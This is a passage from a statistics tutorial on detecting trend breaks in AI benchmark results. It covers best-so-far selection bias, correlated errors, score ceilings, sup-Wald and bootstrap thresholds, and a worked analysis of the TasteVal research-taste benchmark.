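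When a test finds a significant break, the estimated direction of the change is usually right. *Refiltering hypothesis tests to control sign error* (2016) finds that about 20% of significant results have the wrong sign when power is 6%, but that such errors become negligible above about 30% power. So if the test's assumptions hold, a significant acceleration on a short, noisy record is reasonable evidence that progress sped up. The estimated speed-up is probably too large, though, and extrapolating the new slope for several years would multiply the error.

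### Confidence intervals say more than "not significant"

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of breaks that the test would not reject. For a single break term it is

estimate ± (critical value) · σ̂/√S

where σ̂ is the estimate of σ. With twelve points and the break in the middle, the interval extends 0.76σ̂ per interval either side of the estimated slope change, and 2.6σ̂ either side of an estimated level shift.

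Two benchmarks with twelve yearly results each could both show an estimated slope change of an extra 0.1 years' progress per year, with neither estimate significant. On the first, σ̂ is a quarter of a year's progress, so the interval runs from −0.09 to 0.29, which rules out a speed-up of more than about 30%. On the second, σ̂ is two years' progress and the interval runs from −1.4 to 1.6, so the rate of progress could have more than doubled, or progress could have stopped. Reporting only "no significant break" would hide this difference.

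After the test, an interval is also more useful than a power calculation because it uses the observed scatter. Power calculations are for deciding beforehand whether a series is worth testing. Analysts should report the interval whether or not the break is significant. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* shows that when power is below 50%, intervals reported only for significant results contain the true value less often than they should.

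Fitting separate lines to the log of the ImageNet error rate for 2010–2011 and 2012–2017 gives an estimated speed-up of 0.33 a year, with a 95% interval from a slowdown of 0.27 to a speed-up of 0.93. The log error rate fell by an average of 0.40 a year over the whole eight years, so the data are compatible with both a considerable slowdown in 2012 and a speed-up of more than twice the average rate.

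## Why best-so-far results break the tests' assumptions

The p-values and power figures given so far assume that results are independent and scatter evenly around a trend line. Best-so-far results meet neither assumption, and their dates and scores cause further problems. Most of these problems can create false breaks and hide real ones. False breaks are the greater danger, because a test with a nominal 5% false-alarm rate can easily raise false alarms 20% of the time or more.

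### Only the best results survive

A record series includes only results that set a record, so it omits many results that were lowered by bad luck, which makes the errors one-sided.

Suppose nothing improves, and every attempt at a benchmark is an independent draw from the same distribution. The nth attempt is as likely as any earlier one to be the best so far, so it sets a record with probability 1/n. The expected number of records in n attempts is therefore

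1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

If attempts are independent draws from the same distribution, the expected number of records is 5.2 for 100 attempts and 7.5 for 1,000. Krug explains in *Records in a changing world* that this holds for any distribution, as long as ties are impossible. A field that makes no progress can therefore produce enough records to fit a trend line.

If the number of attempts per year stays constant, these records come quickly at first and then become rare. After a record at the 100th attempt, there is an even chance that none of the next 100 attempts will set another. On a chart, this looks like a sudden slowdown in progress.

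A growing number of attempts has the opposite effect. Krug describes a model that Yang devised to study Olympic records, in which the chance of a new record in any period is the number of attempts in that period divided by all attempts so far. The chance in the tenth year is 10% if the number of attempts per year is constant, but it stays near 50% if attempts double every year. Yang estimated that the pool of athletes grew by about 8% between Games, too slowly to explain how often Olympic records were broken.

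AI competitions have grown much faster than that. If ImageNet's 29 entries in 2012, 81 in 2013 and 123 in 2014 had been drawn from the same distribution, the 2013 entries would have had a 74% chance of beating the 2012 record, and the 2014 entries a 53% chance of setting another. So the fact that records fell in those years is weak evidence of better methods. The size of the improvement is more informative, because if the quality of entries follows a normal distribution, the best of 123 is on average only about half a standard deviation better than the best of 29.

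Faster growth in the number of attempts can also produce a lasting slope change. For distributions with an exponential upper tail, every doubling of the total number of attempts raises the expected record by the same amount. If a field used to double its total attempts every two years and now doubles them every year, its expected record will rise twice as fast, which is a real break caused by more effort.

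Luck in the test questions adds to the problem by inflating the best score. Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, consider systems that all have a true accuracy of 90% and take a 3,000-item test. The best observed score averages 91.4% among 100 such systems and 92.0% among 5,000. The bias is smaller when systems make similar mistakes, as real ones do. It is also smaller on larger tests, so it matters little for the ImageNet winners.

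The same luck can hide real progress. Møllersen and Holsbø add a new system with a true accuracy of about 91.1%, high enough to count as significantly better than any single rival. Against 1,000 rivals, it has only a 10% chance of reaching their expected best score, so the real improvement would probably not show up in the record series.

How much selection matters depends on how fast the field progresses relative to the scatter of its results. *Records in stochastic processes* (Wergen, 2012) reviews a model in which quality rises steadily and each result also has a random error. For one bell-shaped error distribution, if each result is expected to be one standard deviation better than the last, 72% of results set records in the long run, and the other 28% are left out of the best-so-far series. If the expected gain is a tenth of a standard deviation, only 12% set records.

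One could ignore the record values and test only how often records occur. *Distribution-free changepoint detection tests based on the breaking of records* (Castillo-Mateo, 2021) presents tests of this kind for cases where only the records survive. They are hard to apply to AI because they require the number of attempts between records, which benchmark data often lack, and because their null hypothesis is that nothing improves at all, so steady progress would also lead to a rejection.

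Tests based on records can date a change late. For the hottest temperature of each year in Madrid, a standard test on all the data dated the change to 1977, while the record tests dated it to 1990. For yearly average temperatures, the standard test gave 1980 and most versions of the record test gave 1994. Castillo-Mateo explains that a gradual change takes time to affect the records, and that the estimated date usually falls just before a record. A break that seems to coincide with a famous record may therefore have begun earlier.

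### Successive records share their errors

Record-setting systems often build on the same code and training data, and sometimes come from the same authors, so if one result is above the trend, the next is likely to be too. The simplest model of this is first-order correlation, in which each error equals ρ times the previous error plus new random noise.

Correlated errors carry less information than independent ones. In a long series, first-order correlation multiplies the variance of an average, or of any other slowly varying estimate, by about

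(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)

At ρ = 0.5 the variance triples, so the true standard error is 1.73 times what the usual formula gives. An estimate that seems to be 1.96 standard errors from zero is actually 1.13 away, so a nominal 5% test of one coefficient rejects a true null hypothesis 26% of the time. A Chow test of two coefficients does so about 37% of the time. The effect is slightly smaller in a short series. The formula for effective sample size in *A Framework for Initial Transient Detection and Statistical Assessment of Convergence* (2025) implies that fifteen results with ρ = 0.5 estimate an average about as precisely as five or six independent ones.

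Break tests on short series also give false alarms somewhat less often than the 26% suggests. With twelve evenly spaced results, a break in the middle and ρ = 0.5, the false alarm rate is roughly 20% for a slope change and 10% for a level shift. The rate is higher for a slope change because correlated errors drift slowly above and below the line, which looks more like a kink than a jump. The fitted line also follows some of this drift, so the residuals are too small and the analyst underestimates the variance by about a third.

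Correlation between successive values can also hide real breaks. Bação (2006), in *The Performance of Structural Change Tests*, simulated series in which each value depends on the one before, with 50 observations on each side of a break. The average shifted by one standard deviation of the noise added at each step. A Chow-type test detected the shift 99% of the time with no dependence, 41% when the dependence was 0.6, and 14% when it was 0.9. The last figure is barely above the 11% false alarm rate for such series, even though the test's regression included the previous value.

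A run of results above the trend could be a break or a slow drift. *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026) discusses the same ambiguity in global temperatures, where some suspect that warming sped up around 2015. Assuming more correlation between successive values makes such a break less convincing, and a short series is not enough to determine how much correlation to assume.

### Why the usual corrections fail on fifteen points

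One common remedy keeps the fitted line but replaces its standard errors with robust ones. The Newey–West method measures how strongly residuals correlate with their neighbours, up to a chosen distance, and adjusts the standard errors accordingly. The Prais–Winsten method instead estimates ρ from the residuals, subtracts ρ times the previous value from each value, and fits the line again.

Both methods need a good estimate of the correlation. Fifteen points give only fourteen neighbouring pairs to estimate it from, and the fitted line has already absorbed part of the drift. Turner, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series*, simulated 10,000 series for each of 800 combinations of length, correlation and break size. Every method underestimated the correlation in short series, and with fewer than 24 points the estimates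 were often negative when the true correlation was positive.

*In praise of Prais‐Winsten* (Bottomley, Ooko and colleagues, 2023) measured how often nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true level shift. The table shows the paper's averages for series of 20 and 50 points. The last column is the corresponding false alarm rate, which should be 5%.

| Method | Intervals containing the true value | Implied false alarm rate |
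|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares, no correction | 84% | 16% |
| Prais–Winsten | 88% | 12% |
| Newey–West | 74% | 26% |

**Robust standard errors can be worse than no correction on short series.** For fewer than 20 points, Bottomley and colleagues suggest either plain least squares or restricted maximum likelihood with a small-sample adjustment. Restricted maximum likelihood reduces the bias in the estimated correlation, but in Turner and colleagues' simulations it produced an answer only about 70% of the time with fewer than 12 points, and they prefer plain least squares at that length.

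Testing for correlation first does not help either. Turner and colleagues found that the usual check, the Durbin–Watson test, never detected correlation with fewer than 12 points, however strong it was, and was inconclusive more than 75% of the time. With 24 points and a correlation of 0.8, the test detected it only 26% of the time.

The choice of method can determine whether a level shift is statistically significant. Turner and colleagues reanalysed 34 months of infection rates from a hospital that had started cleaning rooms with bleach. The p-value for a level shift was 0.002 with Newey–West standard errors and 0.095 with the adjusted version of restricted maximum likelihood.

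Simulation handles the uncertainty better. The analyst simulates series without a break, using the actual dates and several assumed values of ρ, such as 0, 0.3 and 0.6, and finds the threshold that gives a 5% false alarm rate for each value. If the break is significant only when ρ is zero, the evidence is weak. This controls the false alarm rate but does not restore the lost power. *Detecting A Single Change-point* (2022) found that when correlation is strong, a test that ignores it detects far fewer breaks than one that models it, even with the correct threshold.

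### Dates are uneven and often wrong

A regression can handle uneven gaps between results by using the actual dates, but the corrections for correlation usually assume equal spacing. Suppose the correlation between two results halves with each year between them. Results a month apart then have a correlation of 0.94, results a year apart 0.5, and results two years apart 0.25, so a single ρ from one record to the next cannot describe all three.

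Clustering is a more serious problem. Suppose fifteen records come from five yearly conferences, three at each. If they were independent, splitting the line would have to remove 42% of the squared residuals for a Chow test to be significant at the 5% level. But if all the results from one conference share the same error, there are effectively only five data points, and the split would have to remove 99.75%. Treating the fifteen results as independent can therefore make an ordinary good year look like a break.

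Papers also appear some time after the achievements they report. A constant delay only moves a break to a later date, but a changing delay can create one. Suppose a field makes steady progress and publishes its results a year late until the end of 2011, and the delay then shrinks to zero over the next two years. Three years of work appear in those two years, so progress seems 50% faster. After that, the old pace returns, but the results stay a year's progress ahead of the old trend, which is a level shift. The practice of posting papers online before a conference spread at different times in different parts of computer science, and it could have had this kind of effect.

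Irregular publication delays mostly hide breaks by adding scatter. A result dated six months too late appears half a year behind the trend. Where possible, analysts should use the date when a team submitted or first posted a result, and repeat the test with publication dates to see whether the conclusion changes.

### Carrying a record forward adds rows, not evidence

Some analysts convert a record series into daily data by repeating the current record every day until someone beats it. Fifteen records over five years then become more than 1,800 rows. This gives each day equal weight, so a burst of releases does not dominate the fit. But a standard test treats every added row as a new measurement, when it only repeats an old one.

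The eight ImageNet winners show how large the effect can be. Copying each result twelve times leaves both fitted lines exactly where they were and multiplies every sum of squared residuals by twelve. But the Chow test now counts 96 data points instead of eight, so on the log scale F rises from 1.2 to about 28 and the p-value falls from 0.38 to below one in a billion. **Anyone can make a break "significant" by copying the data often enough.**

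Real daily series differ slightly because the record stays flat between improvements, so the trend looks like a staircase. Errors on neighbouring days are almost identical, which keeps the effective sample size close to the number of records. Even much weaker correlation can greatly reduce the effective sample size. *Pitfalls of Climate Network Construction* calculates that when two monthly series each have a correlation of 0.9 from one month to the next, 480 observations give only as much information about how the series are related as about 50 independent ones.

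Connecting the records with straight lines instead of steps makes the daily series smoother but adds no information. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) includes both kinds of daily series among several data preparations, but it compares how well different curves forecast later results and does not compute p-values from the daily rows. For a significance test, the analyst should simulate the original records, convert each simulated series to daily data in the same way, and set the threshold from the test's results on those series.

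### Scores flatten near the ceiling

The best possible score on a benchmark is often below 100%. If 1% of the benchmark's labels are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly still has a measured error of about 1%. As scores approach this limit, the curve flattens, and a break test that fits straight lines can show a slowdown in AI progress when there was none.

In the invented series below, the avoidable error halves every year, and mislabelled questions add a constant 1%.

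| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidable error (%) | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Measured error (%) | 33 | 17 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Fall in measured error | – | 48% | 47% | 44% | 40% | 33% | 25% | 17% |

A Chow test on the log of the measured error, with the break after year 4, gives F ≈ 42 and p ≈ 0.002. In the separate fits, the measured error falls by 47% a year before the break and 25% a year after it, although the systems improved at a constant rate. The ImageNet trend is straighter on a log scale than in raw error rates, but taking logs cannot correct for wrong labels.

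The same ceiling can hide a real acceleration. If the avoidable error in this example fell by 75% a year after year 5 instead of 50%, the measured error would be 1.5%, 1.13% and 1.03% in the last three years. These values are at most half a percentage point below those in the table, a difference that ordinary scatter could easily hide.

Another common choice is the logit scale, the logarithm of accuracy divided by error. It stretches both ends of the accuracy range, whereas the log of the error stretches only the top. When accuracy rises from 1% to 10%, the log of the error changes by just 0.1 and the logit by 2.4, so the logit is better for benchmarks on which early systems answered almost nothing correctly. When errors are small, the two scales are nearly identical, so wrong labels are a problem for the logit too.

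Both scales also magnify noise near the top. On a test with 100 questions, one more correct answer moves the logit by 0.04 at a score of 50 and by 0.7 at a score of 98. The scatter therefore changes along the series, while the Chow test assumes it is constant. Bação simulated this problem with 50 observations before a supposed break and five after it. When the last five had eleven times the variance, the nominal 5% test gave false alarms 51% of the time. When they had half the variance, the rate fell to 0.5%, which would make real breaks harder to detect.

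If a benchmark's limits are known, the analyst can rescale the scores before taking the logit. For one coding benchmark, Epoch AI subtracts the score that guessing would achieve, then divides by the difference between the highest achievable score and the guessing score. With a guessing score of 25% and a highest achievable score of 95%, a score of 60% becomes 50%.

The result is sensitive to the assumed ceiling. In the invented series, subtracting 1% from the measured error before taking logs would make the line straight. Subtracting 1.2% would leave 0.8%, 0.3% and 0.05% for the last three years, which would look like a sharp acceleration. Ending the series before it nears the ceiling avoids having to guess where the ceiling is, but dropping the last three years would leave only five results, too few for a Chow test to detect anything but an almost perfect break.

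## Searching for an unknown date: the sup-Wald test and a 2026 benchmark of research taste

When the break date is unknown, the sup-Wald test takes the largest Chow statistic over all allowed dates, so it needs a higher threshold than a test at one fixed date. On a short series, this can determine whether a break is significant. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, searched the results of 17 AI models for a break, and the largest F on one of their two measures was 7.2. The p-value would have been 0.008 if they had fixed that date in advance, but it was 0.12 after allowing for the search.

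### Why the ordinary F table does not apply

A Chow test at one fixed date raises a false alarm 5% of the time. If an analyst tries twelve dates and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Tests at neighbouring dates use almost the same split of the data, so they tend to agree, and the real figure is lower but still far above 5%.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of dates tested. MacKinnon (2007), in *Bootstrap Hypothesis Testing*, explains that it keeps the false alarm rate at or below its nominal level but can be much too cautious when the tests are correlated. It is still useful on short series because it needs no simulation and gives an upper limit on the threshold.

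Climatologists faced this problem when they looked for undocumented changes at weather stations, such as a moved thermometer. They fitted one trend line before each possible date and another after it. According to an abstract quoted by the British Antarctic Survey, the techniques then in use were biased towards finding too many breaks.

### How the sup-Wald test works

The name comes from "supremum", a mathematical term for the upper limit of a set of values, which here is simply the largest. The test has four steps:

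1. List the candidate dates, leaving out those too close to either end of the series.
2. Compute the Chow statistic F at each one.
3. Take the largest. This is sup-F, and the date that produced it is the estimated break date.
4. Compare sup-F with a threshold that allows for the search.

The eight ImageNet winners, with their results on a log scale, illustrate the first three steps. Requiring at least two results on each side of the break leaves five possible splits.

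| First year after the break | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 0.3 |

Sup-F is 2.7, and the search, which uses no knowledge of AlexNet, puts the break in 2015, the year of ResNet, rather than in 2012, the year of AlexNet. In the two fitted lines, the error rate falls by 31% a year up to 2014, drops sharply in 2015, and then falls by 21% a year. The break is not statistically significant, and even a test with 2015 fixed in advance would give a p-value of 0.18.

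### Trimming

Leaving out dates near the ends is called trimming. A line fitted to two or three results is very unstable, so the statistic can be large at those dates by chance. Hidalgo and Seo, in *Testing for Structural Stability in the Whole Sample*, cite a result by Andrews that without trimming, the usual statistic grows without limit as the series lengthens, even if there is no break. They developed a version with a different scaling that needs no trimming, but its theory also relies on long series.

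Analysts usually exclude 15% of the observations at each end. Zivot's *Lectures on Structural Change* (2003) gives this as Andrews's recommendation for analysts who know nothing about the break date. Hidalgo and Seo object that the choice is artificial, and that two analysts with the same data can reach opposite conclusions by trimming differently. In their simulations, the conventional test had much less power with 15% trimming than with 5%.

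With so few results, trimming can also exclude the date in question. Jaffe and Sherburn required at least three models on each side of a candidate break. That rule would leave only 2013, 2014 and 2015 as candidates on ImageNet. A break in 2012 has only two results before it, so the search could not find it, however large it was.

### Andrews's critical values

Andrews calculated his thresholds for long series, and they depend on the trimming and on how many coefficients may change. For one coefficient and 15% trimming, Zivot reports a 5% Wald threshold of 8.85, compared with 3.84 for a single fixed date. A trend line has two coefficients, which raises the threshold to about 11.7, or F ≈ 5.9 after dividing by two.

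The two forms are easy to confuse. In 2011, a user with three coefficients asked on the mailing list of the econometrics program gretl why the program gave a 1% critical value of 6.02 when Andrews's table had 18.07. The values agree, because 18.07 divided by three, the number of coefficients, is 6.02. In 2003, Andrews reported that the table's original values for eight coefficients were too low, so a nominal 5% test with 15% trimming raised false alarms 8.4% of the time.

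These thresholds are too low for the short series that AI benchmarks produce. The next table compares them with two others that are exact for independent, normally distributed errors. One is the ordinary threshold for a single fixed date, and the other is the Bonferroni threshold, which is the highest a search could need. The correct threshold for a search lies between the two.

| Results | Dates searched | F threshold for one fixed date | Andrews's threshold | Bonferroni threshold |
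|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 6.9 | 5.9 | 18.0 |
| 12 | 7 | 4.5 | 5.9 | 9.8 |
| 17 | 12 | 3.8 | 5.9 | 8.6 |

**With eight results, Andrews's threshold for a break date found by searching is lower than the exact threshold for a date fixed in advance.** Andrews's threshold must be too low here, since searching can only make a large F more likely. It comes from large-sample theory, which treats σ as known. With eight results and four fitted coefficients, only four degrees of freedom remain for estimating σ, so F is often large just because the estimate of σ is small.

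On a short record, the result can even depend on how the Wald statistic is defined. Perron and Yamamoto (2012), in *On the Usefulness or Lack Thereof of Optimality Criteria for Structural Change*, divide the fall in the sum of squared residuals by the two-line fit's sum, then multiply by the number of observations. Multiplying F by the number of coefficients, k, gives the same formula with the number of observations reduced by 2k. The first form is 2% larger with 200 observations and 50% larger with twelve, so the same data could pass Andrews's threshold in one form and fail it in the other.

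The published thresholds are also not strictly valid for a trend line, even in a long series. The theory behind them assumes that the explanatory variables fluctuate in the same way throughout the series, as an interest rate might, but a date only increases. Hansen (1998), in *Testing for Structural Change in Conditional Models*, showed that the distribution of sup-F changes when the behavior of the explanatory variables changes over the sample.

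The tables still work for the cases they were designed for. When MacKinnon simulated regressions with two coefficients, no trend and 50 to 400 observations, the large-sample test worked very well. With more coefficients, it raised too many false alarms.

### Averages instead of the maximum

Andrews and Ploberger proposed two alternatives that use the statistics at all the candidate dates. If W is the Wald form at one date, the mean version is the average of W. The exponential version is

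ln(average of e^(W/2))

which gives more weight to the high values. For the five ImageNet dates, the mean version is about 2.7 and the exponential version about 1.8. Each has its own table of critical values. Zivot notes that both can have more power than the maximum, but neither indicates when the break happened.

The theory that favours these versions assumes breaks that become very small as the series grows. Perron and Yamamoto argue that it is a poor guide in practice. They compared sup-Wald with a later test by Elliott and Müller, which is also optimal for very small breaks, on US real interest rates from 1961 to 1986. Rates had jumped by more than seven percentage points in 1980, a break that is obvious on a chart. Sup-Wald was 74.5, far above its threshold, but the Elliott and Müller test did not reject the hypothesis of no break even at the 10% level. Only large breaks are detectable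 in ten to twenty results, so a small advantage in detecting tiny ones is worth little, and sup-Wald also suggests a date for the break.

### Bootstrap critical values

The alternative to a table is to find out how large sup-F becomes on artificial series that have no break but otherwise resemble the real one. MacKinnon describes the standard method, the residual bootstrap. For a trend line it works as follows:

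1. Fit a single line to all the results and keep its residuals.
2. Build an artificial series on the same dates. At each date, take the height of the fitted line and add a residual drawn at random, with replacement, from those in step 1.
3. Run the whole search on the artificial series, with the same candidate dates, and record its sup-F.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. The p-value is the share of artificial series whose sup-F exceeds the real one. The 5% critical value is the level that only 5% of them exceed.

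Step 3 is essential because an analyst who tested only the chosen date in each artificial series would get the fixed-date threshold again. The number of repetitions matters less. If the true p-value is 0.05, the random error in the estimate is about 0.007 with 999 repetitions and 0.002 with 9,999.

This procedure deals with both faults of the tables, because the artificial series have the right length and dates. Diebold and Chen (1996), in *Testing Structural Stability with Endogenous Breakpoint*, compared bootstrap and large-sample thresholds on series in which each value depends on earlier ones. Only the bootstrap thresholds were consistently accurate, including in smaller samples.

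For a trend line, an even better option is to draw errors from a normal distribution instead of reusing the residuals. The height and slope of the true line do not affect F, and neither does σ, because F is a ratio. If the errors are independent and normal, the distribution of sup-F therefore depends only on the dates, and the test has exactly the right size for any number of results.

That exactness depends on assuming normality. Reusing the residuals avoids the assumption, but with fifteen results there are only fifteen residuals to draw from, so one unusual result appears repeatedly in the artificial series. Running both versions is an easy way to check whether the choice affects the result.

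### What the bootstrap still assumes

Drawing residuals at random changes their order, which is valid only if the errors are independent and have the same variance throughout. Real benchmark results often violate both conditions, and the bootstrap then gives a precise estimate of how the test behaves under errors unlike those in the data.

Unequal variance is easier to handle. The wild bootstrap leaves each residual at its own date and randomly keeps or reverses its sign, so a noisy period stays noisy in every artificial series. Hansen's fixed-regressor bootstrap has a variant that does this. The software company Estima describes Hansen's method as randomising only the residuals and leaving the explanatory variables unchanged. Boldea, Cornea-Madeira and Hall (2017), in *Bootstrapping Structural Change Tests*, simulated series whose variance depended on recent values and found that the wild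 bootstrap did better than the large-sample tables, even with as many as 480 observations.

Correlated errors are harder to handle. One method estimates the correlation from the residuals and builds it into the artificial series, and another draws blocks of neighbouring residuals instead of single ones. Fifteen results are too few for the first method, and MacKinnon warns that the second often needs quite a large sample. Trying several assumed correlations therefore remains the best option for short series.

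Boldea and colleagues also proved that the ordinary and wild bootstraps give valid sup-F and sup-Wald tests under stated conditions. This proof, too, is for series whose length grows without limit. For seventeen results, the best support for these tests comes from simulations on series of the same length.

### The price of the search

Searching reduces power because real breaks also have to pass the higher threshold. In the earlier example of twelve yearly results, with a σ of one year's progress and a rate that doubles halfway through, a Chow test at the known date had 58% power. With Andrews's threshold of 5.9 instead of 4.5, F at the true date passes only 45% of the time.

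But a threshold of 5.9 is too low for twelve results. When there is no break, F at a single fixed date exceeds it 2.7% of the time, and searching seven dates makes a false positive more likely. F at the true date exceeds the Bonferroni threshold of 9.8 only 22% of the time. A search with the correct threshold therefore has a 22% to 45% chance of confirming a doubling at the date it happened. The search will sometimes find a break at a neighbouring date instead, which adds some power but gives the wrong date.

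The minimum detectable slope change is 1.3σ per interval for a Chow test at a known date. It rises to about 1.5σ if F at the true date must exceed Andrews's threshold, and to about 1.8σ if it must exceed Bonferroni's.

Analysts can recover part of this loss by restricting the search. For example, someone who suspects a change around a particular event can name three candidate dates before looking at the results. With twelve results, this lowers the Bonferroni threshold from 9.8 to 7.1. The reason for choosing those dates has to come from outside the series, because picking a window around the steepest part of the chart amounts to searching the series by eye.

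### TasteVal: two measures from the same experiments

Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn of P-Zero Research built TasteVal to measure what they call experimental research taste, the ability to design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. The benchmark has eight AI research tasks, such as choosing data for training a language model. The model being tested only proposes experiments and reads the reports, while a separate coding agent, the same one in every run, writes and runs the code. Each model gets six runs per task, and each run can use up to 40 hours on one H100 AI processor. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline.

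They summarised each model with two numbers:

- The compute multiplier measures speed. If the experts needed 40 hours to reach a certain score and a model reached it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2.
- The performance multiplier measures the final score, however long it took. A weak starting solution counts as 0 and the experts' final score as 1.

The benchmark covers 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, but the trend excludes three that were not at the frontier when they came out. That leaves 17, from GPT-4 in June 2023 to Opus 5.5 in 2026. A frontier model stays in the series even if it did worse than an earlier one. GPT-5.4, for example, had a lower compute multiplier than GPT-5.2. The series is therefore not strictly a record of best-so-far results, and the selection of lucky results that distorts such records is less of a concern.

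Jaffe and Sherburn fitted straight lines to the logarithm of each measure, so a constant slope means a constant doubling time. They computed F at each of the twelve release dates with at least three models on either side, and obtained p-values from 3,000 artificial series. The table also gives the p-values the same F would have had at a date fixed in advance, assuming normal errors.

| | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
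|---|---|---|
| R² of a single line | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Sup-F | 26.5 | 7.2 |
| Date of the largest F | 11 December 2025 | 11 December 2025 |
| Squared residuals removed by the break | 80% | 53% |
| p-value if the date had been fixed | 0.00003 | 0.008 |
| The same after Bonferroni correction | 0.0003 | 0.09 |
| Bootstrap p-value | below 0.001 | 0.12 |

The compute multiplier has a clear break at the release of GPT-5.2. Fitting separate lines before and after the release raises R² from 0.82 to 0.96. The doubling time fell from 14.0 months to 3.0.

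The final scores have no significant break, but Andrews's table would have indicated one, because their sup-F of 7.2 is well above his 5% threshold of 5.9. An analyst who relied on the table would have reported two accelerations, both in December 2025, one of which is not significant after a proper correction for the search.

The bootstrap p-value for the final scores, 0.12, is higher than the Bonferroni figure of 0.09, which should be an upper limit. This is probably because the limit holds only for normal errors and the 17 residuals do not look normal. Neither figure is significant.

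### Why one series gives a clear verdict and the other does not

A single line fits both measures about equally well, but the size of the change relative to the scatter differs between them. Jaffe and Sherburn's published model scores and fits allow a rough calculation.

For the compute multiplier, σ around the two lines is about 0.4 doublings, so a typical model lies about 30% above or below its trend. Extending the trend of the six models before GPT-5.2 to the autumn of 2026 gives a multiplier of about 0.2. Opus 5.5 reached 2.3, which is 3.5 doublings higher, or nearly 9σ.

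For the final scores, σ is smaller, at about 0.26 doublings, but the change is also smaller. Extending the earlier trend gives a score of about 0.55, and Opus 5.5 reached 1.14, which is one doubling higher, or 4σ. In an evenly spaced series, a slope change must move the last result about 4σ to 6σ from the old trend to be reliably detectable, even when the date of the change is known. The change in the final scores is at the bottom of that range, before allowing for the search over possible dates.

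The two measures can differ this much because scores improve more slowly as a run goes on. Near the end, a small improvement may take many hours, so a model that finishes slightly ahead of the experts may have passed their best score much earlier. Opus 5.5's final scores were only 14% better than the experts', but its multiplier implies that it matched them in less than half the computing time.

The relationship between the two measures has also changed. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the final score rose 2.4-fold and the compute multiplier about fourfold. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the final score rose only 1.6-fold, while the compute multiplier rose eightfold. The first comparison is noisy, since Opus 4.5 had the same compute multiplier as GPT-5 but a lower final score. Part of the acceleration in the compute multiplier may therefore come from how the measure converts scores into hours. The ImageNet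 error rates had the same problem, since the evidence for a break depended on the scale.

The claim that "research taste began improving almost five times as fast" is true on only one of the two scales. The compute multiplier is still the right scale for measuring how much computing time better experiments can save, and its break is relevant to forecasts of AI research. The other scale is the right one for measuring how good the final results are.

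### What the result for final scores leaves open

Jaffe and Sherburn write that a model's final score "shows no acceleration". Their test shows only that the evidence for an acceleration is not strong enough to rule out chance. Splitting the line would raise R² from 0.83 to about 0.92, and the estimated doubling time for the six models before GPT-5.2 is roughly 28 months, about twice the 14.6 months of the single trend. A test with the Bonferroni threshold would detect a true change of the estimated size at that date only about 46% of the time.

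The result also doesn't suggest a hidden break. A search picks the date where the change looks largest, so the estimated change is probably too big. Both measures peak on the same date, but this adds little evidence because they come from the same runs of the same models. If GPT-5.2 was lucky on these eight tasks, both measures would show it.

### How certain are the date and the new rate?

A low p-value means that a single line does not describe the series, but the estimated date of the break can still be wrong. To measure the uncertainty in that date, Jaffe and Sherburn used a second bootstrap, which, unlike the one behind the p-values, does not remove the break. It draws eight tasks with replacement from the original eight, draws new runs within each task, recalculates every model's score, and searches for the break again.

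In 1,000 such draws, the break fell on 11 December 2025, the release date of GPT-5.2, in only 48%. It fell on the release of GPT-5.4 in another 20%, and on the release of Opus 4.7 or Opus 4.5 in most of the rest. The data therefore support a change somewhere between late 2025 and the spring of 2026, but do not single out GPT-5.2.

The 95% interval for the new doubling time is 1.7 to 5.0 months. Fixing the break date at 11 December narrows the interval to 2.3 to 4.8 months, but this understates the uncertainty because the date is itself an estimate. The interval for the old doubling time is very wide, 6.6 to 54 months, because only six models came before the break. The old and new intervals still do not overlap.

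Jaffe and Sherburn also repeated the analysis with various changes. The break remained significant in at least 91% of draws in every case except when they dropped the two newest models, which lowered the figure to 82%. The break does not appear to come from their measuring method. A model far below the experts cannot be compared with them directly, so they measured the oldest models against GPT-4 and the newest against Opus 5.0, then converted the results. Changing the reference model could produce a false break, but the first switch comes about a year before December 2025 and the second several months after it. Comparing every model directly with the experts left the new doubling time almost the same.

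Correlated errors are a more serious worry, because the p-value is calculated as if there were none. Eleven of the 17 models came out within about a year, several from the same company, and they probably share data and methods. In the earlier twelve-point example, a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring errors raised the false alarm rate for a slope change from 5% to about 20%, as if F were 2.7 times too large. Dividing the F of 26.5 by 2.7 gives 9.8, still above the Bonferroni threshold of 8.6. The break would probably still be significant with a correlation of that strength, but not with a much stronger one.

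The cause of the break is less certain than its existence. Jaffe and Sherburn ran nearly all the reasoning models at their highest available setting, but those settings have changed. Opus 4.5 had a fixed allowance for reasoning, whereas Opus 4.6 and later models in that family ran at a setting called "max". Opus 5.0's compute multiplier rose from 0.58 at low effort to 1.29 at maximum effort, so some of the faster progress may come from letting models think for longer. General progress does not fully explain the break, since a break at GPT-5.2 also appears when Epoch AI's index of general capability replaces the date on the horizontal axis (sup-F = 14.5, p = 0.003).

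The test cannot show that the change was sudden. Sup-F compares one straight line with two, so a smooth upward curve can also produce a large value. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the residuals from the single line were positive at both ends and negative in the middle, a pattern that either a sharp kink or a gradual bend would produce. A line with a kink but no jump gave a similar doubling time after the break, about 2.5 months. The search also allowed only one break, so two smaller changes a few months apart would have looked much the same.

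## Estimating several breaks: the Bai–Perron method on fifteen points

A search for a single break can be misleading if the trend changed more than once. The Bai–Perron method looks for several breaks at once, but Bai and Perron designed it for long series. With fifteen results, it can suggest a date for one break and compare one break with none, but it cannot reliably tell one break from two.

### How the method finds the dates

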